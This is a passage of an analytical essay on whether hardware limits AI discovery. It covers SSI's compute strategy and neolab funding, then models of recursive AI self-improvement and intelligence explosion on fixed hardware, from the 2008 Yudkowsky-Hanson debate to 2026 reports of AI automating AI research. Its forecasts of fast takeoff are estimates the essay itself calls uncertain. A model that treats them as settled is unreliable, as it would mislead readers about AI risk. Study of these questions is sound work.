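He agreed that hardware can hold research back. Researchers in the 1990s had good ideas, but their computers allowed only tiny demonstrations that convinced nobody. He argued that by 2025 computers were powerful enough to prove most ideas. More computation still helps a company build the best possible system, especially when its rivals all use the same methods, but a company trying a different approach does not need the maximum amount of computation to show that the approach works.

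Sutskever also argued that the gap between SSI and its rivals was smaller than their budgets suggested, because the rivals spend much of their computing power on serving users and have some of their researchers work on product features. They split the rest among many projects and types of data.

Patel replied that OpenAI was spending an estimated $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had ever raised. Sutskever's answer can be checked against Epoch AI's projection that OpenAI would spend about $17 billion on compute in 2025, including about $9 billion on research. If SSI had spent its entire $3 billion on compute over three years, or $1 billion a year, OpenAI's spending would be about 17 times as large, or 9 times without the cost of serving users. If OpenAI then divided its research compute equally among more than nine projects, SSI could put more compute into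 one idea than OpenAI put into any of its own.

That is plausible, but when one of OpenAI's small projects shows promise, managers can move computing power to it from other projects. SSI has no comparable reserve, and it has to divide its budget among ideas until it knows which one is right. Patel asked how SSI would recognise the next Transformer among 50 candidates. If it split $1 billion a year equally among them, each would get $20 million, enough for three or four training runs like V3's but not for the much larger tests that might expose a hidden weakness.

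Sutskever's answer depends partly on judgement. Later in the interview, he explained that a programming error can make an experiment fail even when the idea is sound. A researcher needs a strong prior belief to decide whether to keep looking for the error, and Sutskever bases his on simplicity and on what seems fundamental about the brain. Such a belief would help a small laboratory avoid discarding a good idea too early, but it could equally keep the laboratory working on a bad one for years. A bigger experiment is one of the few ways to find out whether the idea is good.

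SSI's research concerns generalisation, or how well a system applies what it has learned to new situations. Sutskever said that a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, while AI models need vastly more practice and still make strange mistakes. He took this as proof that a better learning method exists, but declined to describe his ideas in public. He also mentioned a possible obstacle, which is that human neurons may do more computation than people think. If so, the better method might need far more hardware than he expects.

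### Do the old examples still apply?

Sutskever argued that discoveries need little hardware, citing AlexNet, which used two GPUs, and the Transformer, whose experiments each used no more than 64. He estimated that those 64 equal about two of today's GPUs. He also mentioned the 2015 image network ResNet and OpenAI's o1, which introduced long reasoning before an answer.

One objection is that everyone's hardware was small in 2012 and 2017, so these teams were not necessarily at a disadvantage. AlexNet dates from the period, described in Sutskever's June 2017 email, when a large cluster could not speed up a single experiment. A second GPU cluster would not have helped its creators much, whereas a laboratory today can use all of a large cluster on one idea.

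The other three examples came from large or well-funded organisations: the Transformer from Google, ResNet from Microsoft and o1 from OpenAI. Their researchers used modest hardware by choice and could ask for more when a result looked promising. Patel argued, and Sutskever accepted, that the Transformer became the standard design only after others had tested it at increasingly large scales. Building o1 also required a capable language model, which OpenAI had already paid to train. A laboratory starting from nothing would have to train its own or use a published one.

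These examples still support a weaker claim: the experiments that revealed each idea were much smaller than the largest runs of the time or the ones that followed. Barnett found that the compute typically needed has since risen, but he projects that a median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the V3 run. A group with eight GPUs cannot afford that much compute, but SSI can afford it thousands of times over.

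### SSI asks for a bigger computer

In July 2026, eight months after the interview, SSI announced, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). It expected Nvidia's investment to increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months. Daniel Levy, a co-founder, said the right arrangement for deep learning is a small, excellent team with a big computer.

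This is close to the sequence Yudkowsky planned in 1999, in which a project uses the hardware it has until its program shows promise, then looks for much more. SSI also faced Goertzel's old problem of convincing a funder without a public demonstration. It solved this by giving Nvidia "rare access" to its secret research, according to Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026). Nvidia's approval is some evidence that the research is promising, since its engineers could judge what they saw, but Nvidia also gains a customer that had previously used Google's chips.

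By late August, SSI had published no research in two years, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026). The investor Gavin Baker had said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in SSI, then said he had tried the year's most important new model but did not name it. Many people guessed that it was Sutskever's. In October, Singh still described SSI by its funding and goal rather than by any released model.

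### Money before results

SSI is the most extreme case of a broader change, in which new AI labs raise large sums before they release a product. Singh cites The Economist's count of 29 new research labs, or "neolabs", founded over two years, which had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35 percent had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code. Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded in 2025 after leaving OpenAI, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before it had a product. It has since launched Tinker, a service that lets researchers and developers adapt AI models to their own purposes.

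Investors in these companies have provided early the kind of funding that OpenAI got only after years of work and a victory at Dota 2. They have accepted the founders' earlier work in place of a demonstration. Goertzel could not raise $25 million even with a partly finished program, while Sutskever raised $1 billion within four months because he had helped create AlexNet and the GPT models.

But this money covers the middle of a project more than its end. SSI's $8 billion would pay for less than two months of OpenAI's computing at the 2026 rate. If The Economist's total includes SSI and Thinking Machines, the other 27 laboratories have raised an average of about $480 million each, enough for experiments but not for a final run at the leaders' scale, let alone for serving millions of users. Investors now pay for research compute at the start, but a laboratory that succeeds will still have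 to raise money for the last stage, and SSI has already had to ask investors for more.

### What would settle the question

The best evidence that weak hardware is enough for discovery would be a method that a small group found first, with little total computation, failures included, and that the richest laboratories then adopted in their largest runs. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention comes fairly close. At V3's price, the experiments that Barnett counted would have cost less than $300,000. But that count omits DeepSeek's failed experiments, and the leading American laboratories keep their designs secret, so outsiders cannot check whether they use the method.

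Evidence on the other side would be ideas that small groups tested and abandoned but a richer laboratory later made work at a larger scale. Such cases are hard to find because groups seldom publish what they abandon.

SSI could provide evidence by publishing what its methods achieved on the TPUs it used before the Nvidia deal. If the methods already beat standard training on those TPUs, SSI made the discovery before it had the larger computer. If the advantage appeared only after the tenfold increase, Sutskever needed more hardware than he thought in 2025. A successful model alone would not show which of these happened.

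One success among 29 neolabs would not prove much, because with that many attempts one may succeed by luck. A more informative test would compare how many widely adopted methods the neolabs produce for their $23 billion with how many the leading laboratories produce for the same research spending.

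## AI systems improving AI software on a fixed stock of hardware

So far, people have found most of the improvements that reduced the computing power needed to train or run AI. Under the seed AI hypothesis, the program will eventually find such improvements itself. Once an AI can do AI research, each improvement it finds lets the same computers run more copies of it, and the extra copies find the next improvement sooner. Yudkowsky expected Elisson to reach this stage on a rented supercomputer and then improve itself.

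But software ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger.

### Two loops in numbers

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare the two outcomes in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their simple model, a fixed set of computers can at first run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. The table continues their example for a few more doublings.

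| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers | Fading loop: papers needed | Fading loop: months | Accelerating loop: papers needed | Accelerating loop: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both loops. In the fading loop, each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, but there are only twice as many researchers to write them, so it takes longer. In the accelerating loop, each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers, so it takes less time than the last. The four doublings in the last column take about 5.4 months. Adding more rows would bring the total closer to eight months but never past it, so the model predicts infinitely efficient software after eight months, though real software would reach some physical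 limit first.

The model reduces to one number, the return to research, or *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. The loop accelerates if *r* is greater than 1 and fades if it is less. In the table, *r* is about 0.6 for the fading loop and 1.7 for the accelerating one. The general rule is:

*Time for a doubling = time for the previous doubling x 2^(1/r - 1)*

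The self-improvement loop starts only when the AI can do every part of the research. A project whose computers are too weak to train or run such an AI gets no help from the loop, and must still either raise money for better hardware or wait for people to develop better software.

### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this kind of loop in a series of blog posts in 2008. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky called Moore's law "a red herring" and doubted that anyone could use it to forecast when AI would arrive. He wanted to know whether each improvement would speed up the process that produced it, again and again. A compiler that optimises its own code speeds itself up only once, which he compared to buying a single bond. In his 1999 plan, such a compiler had been an important step towards the seed AI.

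A reader, Tim Tyler, objected that the computer industry already improves itself, because engineers use computers to design faster chips. Yudkowsky did not think slow computers were what held chip engineers back. The feedback would be much stronger if the engineers were programs running on their own chips. Suppose they need 18 months of thought to double a chip's speed. The first doubling takes 18 months, the second nine and the third four and a half, and the whole series ends within three years. Yudkowsky accepted that a loop with weak returns would not accelerate like this. The example depends on someone manufacturing each new chip, whereas an AI on fixed hardware must get all of its gains from software.

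In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky expected a sudden change once an AI understood AI theory as human researchers do. He thought the ability to rewrite its own source code would not be enough. One commenter suspected that the code of a working AI would be short and already well optimised, and that a learning process would create the mind. This describes today's models quite well, since most of their ability is in their parameters. An AI that discovers a better way to train therefore still has to train a successor, which takes a lot of hardware and often months.

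Hanson expected a gradual change. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he compared AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in which many people invented things over decades or centuries, each invention making others possible. If he was right, a project with a fixed set of computers would gain more from other people's chips and software than from its own self-improvement loop. *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* (2008), another post in the debate, describes how such a loop could still start inside one project if it simulated copies of its own engineers and ran them faster than human speed.

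The two sides relied mostly on historical comparisons, which each could interpret in its own favour. In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed that everyone instead write down a curve showing how much improvement a given investment brings, so that historical data could rule out some of them. The return *r* is a simple version of such a curve.

### Shulman's dilemma

Moravec and others argued that cheap computers would exceed the brain's processing power within a few decades, and that human-level software would follow within two more decades. Critics usually attack the second claim, because people can have a fast computer without knowing how to write the software. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) asked what would happen if the critics were right.

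In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for an AI transition that is both late and smooth. If hardware is the limit, human-level AI may come soon, but without a hardware overhang the intelligence explosion can at first grow only as fast as the hardware. If software is the limit, AI will come late and with a large overhang. For example, if the software arrives 20 years after the hardware for one copy became affordable, and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, the same money will pay for about 840 copies.

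They suspected that software progress was slow because research has to happen in sequence. Ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot match 1,000 people working for ten, since they cannot design the next experiment until they have the results of the last. The 840 copies would have the same problem. A project could use the spare hardware to run fewer copies at higher speed, as far as its chips allow, but even a fast researcher has to wait for an experiment to finish.

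Training weakens the dilemma, because even if hardware is the limit, the hardware needed to train a model may be enough to run many copies of it. Forethought estimated in 2025 that a cluster able to train a leading model could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. An AI could then come early and still improve suddenly. But the first AI researchers may need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, and hardware would be scarce again until the software improved.

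### Forethought's estimate of the return

Eth and Davidson estimated *r* by comparing the growth of software efficiency in several fields with the growth of research effort. Epoch AI had already done most of the calculations.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, used in industrial planning | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
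| Data needed to train game-playing programs | 1.6 |
| Programs that test whether logical conditions can all be true | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It is a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year divided by the 7 percent growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Eth and Davidson gave most weight to image recognition, which they considered closest to modern AI.

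They then adjusted the estimate by judgement. They raised it to a range of about 1 to 4 because the data mostly leave out improvements made after training and entirely new abilities, each of which might double *r*. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because all the historical progress happened while researchers were getting more computing power, and a project with fixed hardware would not get more.

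That range covers very different outcomes. Eth and Davidson thought software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and guessed that it might double every month or two once AI did all the research. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one month and *r* stays constant. A 10,000-fold gain would close the gap in the first section's example.

| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 10,000-fold gain |
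|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 31 months | Over 800 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 10 months | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 months | 13 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 2.8 months | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times as long | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

Even a fading loop can cut hardware needs sharply at first. With an *r* of 0.7, the hardware needed for a fixed ability falls to about a thirtieth in ten months, which would matter a great deal if the AI could already do the work of a human researcher. Eth and Davidson thought an accelerating loop was "at least decently likely" on fixed hardware, but said they could not be confident either way. Their caution is better supported than their prediction, because the most important adjustment to the estimates, the one for fixed hardware, is a guess.

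### Experiments and training runs take hardware

The main objection to Forethought's case is that researchers need computers to test ideas. If growing hardware was the real cause of past software progress, a million AI researchers sharing a fixed cluster would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. They would also run out of easy discoveries sooner, because people have been able to look for new methods each time computing reached a larger scale, and a fixed cluster would never reach one.

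Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computation that experiments need. If someone finds a way to train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can experiment with such models. Researchers can also extrapolate from small runs, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI systems doing the research, with plenty of time to think, could find bugs before a run starts, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as its result is clear. They might even design programs explicitly instead of training them, an approach similar to Yudkowsky's 1999 plan.

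Training time is a separate obstacle, because if each generation of AI takes months to train, each cycle of improvement takes at least that long. A project could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten the runs. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut the next run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

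Later work has not resolved the objection about experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) improves on the simple model by separating gains in efficiency, which let more AI researchers run on the same chips, from gains in capability, which let AI do tasks that only people could do before. It also accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. But it explicitly leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it cannot show whether such shortages would stop the loop.

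### Can more researchers make up for less computing power?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to computing power and a laboratory responds by using 2 percent more computing power per researcher, σ is 2. Each can largely replace the other when σ is above 1, but a shortage of either holds back the whole project when σ is below 1.

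Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for the research effort produced by a combination of the two:

*Effort = (a x compute^((σ-1)/σ) + (1-a) x researchers^((σ-1)/σ))^(σ/(σ-1))*

Here *a* is the weight given to computing power. The formula has special forms when σ is 0 or 1. The next table assumes that *a* is one half and that a project gets far more researchers but no more computing power.

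| σ | Effort with 100 times as many researchers | Effort with a million times as many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | No change |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | 250,000 times |

With a σ of 0.5, even a million times as many AI researchers would only double the effort. The loop could then accelerate without limit only if each improvement made the next one sufficiently easier to find. But then a constant number of human researchers would also have produced an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

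They estimated σ from data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations in all, each covering one company in one year. They compared wages with the cost of computing and looked at how much computing power each company used per employee. Their two versions of the model gave opposite answers:

- When the input is computing power, σ is 2.58. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies shifted so strongly towards it that it took a growing share of their spending. It appears to have replaced some of the work of researchers.
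- When the input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, σ is -0.10. The formula does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The largest models grew so fast that each experiment of this kind became more expensive relative to researchers. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, which suggests that they could not do without them.

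Both versions use the same spending data but differ on what counts as a useful experiment. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, better chips and software let them run more and more experiments. If they have to test ideas near the size of the latest model, a better algorithm does not let them run more, because it improves the experiments and the latest model by the same proportion.

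This exposes a weakness in Forethought's reply. Learning from models a thousandth of the full size gives a project a one-time, 1,000-fold increase in the number of experiments it can run. To keep the loop going, AI researchers would have to get steadily better at extrapolating from smaller and smaller models. They may well do so, but OpenAI's success with GPT-4 is not evidence that they will.

The estimate of 2.58 is also sensitive to the method used. Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis in several ways and described the results as qualitatively similar, but when they changed how they calculated the price of computing, the estimate fell to 0.89. That is below the threshold of 1, although with a standard error of about 0.1, the true value could be slightly above it. The second version gave figures close to or below zero in every test.

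That consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second version depends heavily on one assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They warn that their estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio did change. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests that even the one-third figure is doubtful, since only a tenth of research and development compute went to final training runs.

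Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) suggest a more direct test in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A laboratory would give its teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. Using AI labour instead of people would make the test cheaper. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

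### What AI companies reported in 2026

Most of the evidence about AI doing AI research comes from companies that sell AI and take the measurements themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, contains one of the clearest examples. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

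This is a small version of the loop, since an AI is reducing the computation needed to train an AI. It is good evidence that models have become much better at one part of research, where someone else sets the goal and the computer can check every attempt. It does not show that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster. Anthropic notes that the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have already removed much of the waste from code that runs on expensive clusters. An earlier result on real training was far smaller. According to Whitfill and Wu, AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's AI agent for finding better algorithms, cut a language model's training time by 1 percent.

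A large speedup in one part of a process also has a limited effect on the whole. If an AI makes half of a job 52 times faster and the other half takes as long as before, the whole job becomes 1.96 times faster. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

Anthropic also had several copies of Claude study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which is an open research question. Two people had closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The copies closed 97 percent after a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, although people chose the question and the scoring. Their method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells, a risk of any research on small models.

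The results for research judgement are weaker. Anthropic asked models what they would have done next at 129 moments when a researcher had followed an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

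In a March 2026 survey of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let people produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic believed the true figure was somewhat lower, and has since reported finding no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. These results are compatible, because someone who writes code four times faster may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish, or may spend the time saved on work that would not otherwise have been worth doing.

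In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". By OpenAI's own measurements, the system can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. This is well short of the AI in Forethought's model, which does all the research itself.

OpenAI had also reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. OpenAI evidently finds this work valuable, but we can't tell how large the share is now without knowing where it started. A starting share of 0.1 percent, for example, would have grown to 10 percent. On a fixed stock of hardware, running AI researchers leaves fewer chips for their experiments.

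### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the whole loop instead of one task. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on Ho and colleagues' scale of combined test scores. They asked how much one extra point has to add to research for the loop to sustain itself without more people or training compute. The calculation has three parts:

1. They estimated that software efficiency and the resources used in research had both been growing about threefold a year. This gives a return to research of 1, so each doubling of efficiency needs twice as much effort as the last.
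2. Past models suggest that a doubling of efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points.
3. Those 4.5 points therefore have to double the amount of research, which requires about 15 percent more from each point.

One estimate of the actual gain compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. It assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had no effect on productivity and that Opus 4.8 increased it fourfold, a figure from Anthropic's survey. This implies a productivity gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about 47 percent, and the next doubling would take roughly a third longer, so the loop is too weak to keep each doubling as fast as the last.

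The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added 19 percent, which is more than enough. But the survey figure is very likely too high, and it measures the output of people, who are only one input to research.

The threshold is just as uncertain. If software efficiency grows about tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's more recent best guess, and nothing else changes, the threshold would fall to about 7 percent and the loop would already be sustaining itself. That is probably too optimistic, because companies have also greatly increased the computing power they devote to AI researchers, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers the laboratories would have to publish, including how fast their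 efficiency is improving and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI.

It also assumes that better algorithms are equally useful at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the biggest gains depend on scale, fixed hardware is a more serious limit. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

*Capability = (algorithm quality or training compute, whichever is smaller) x training compute*

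If training compute stays at 100 units, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further to 1,000 adds nothing, because the algorithms would then need a bigger computer than the project has. A seed AI in this position could keep inventing better designs for its successor but could not use them until someone bought more hardware.

In practice, few companies would keep their hardware fixed while their AI was improving. Better models bring in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. This second feedback loop, through the economy, is slower because it requires building chips, power stations and data centres, and other people can stop the construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report by The Economist that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months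 of 2026.
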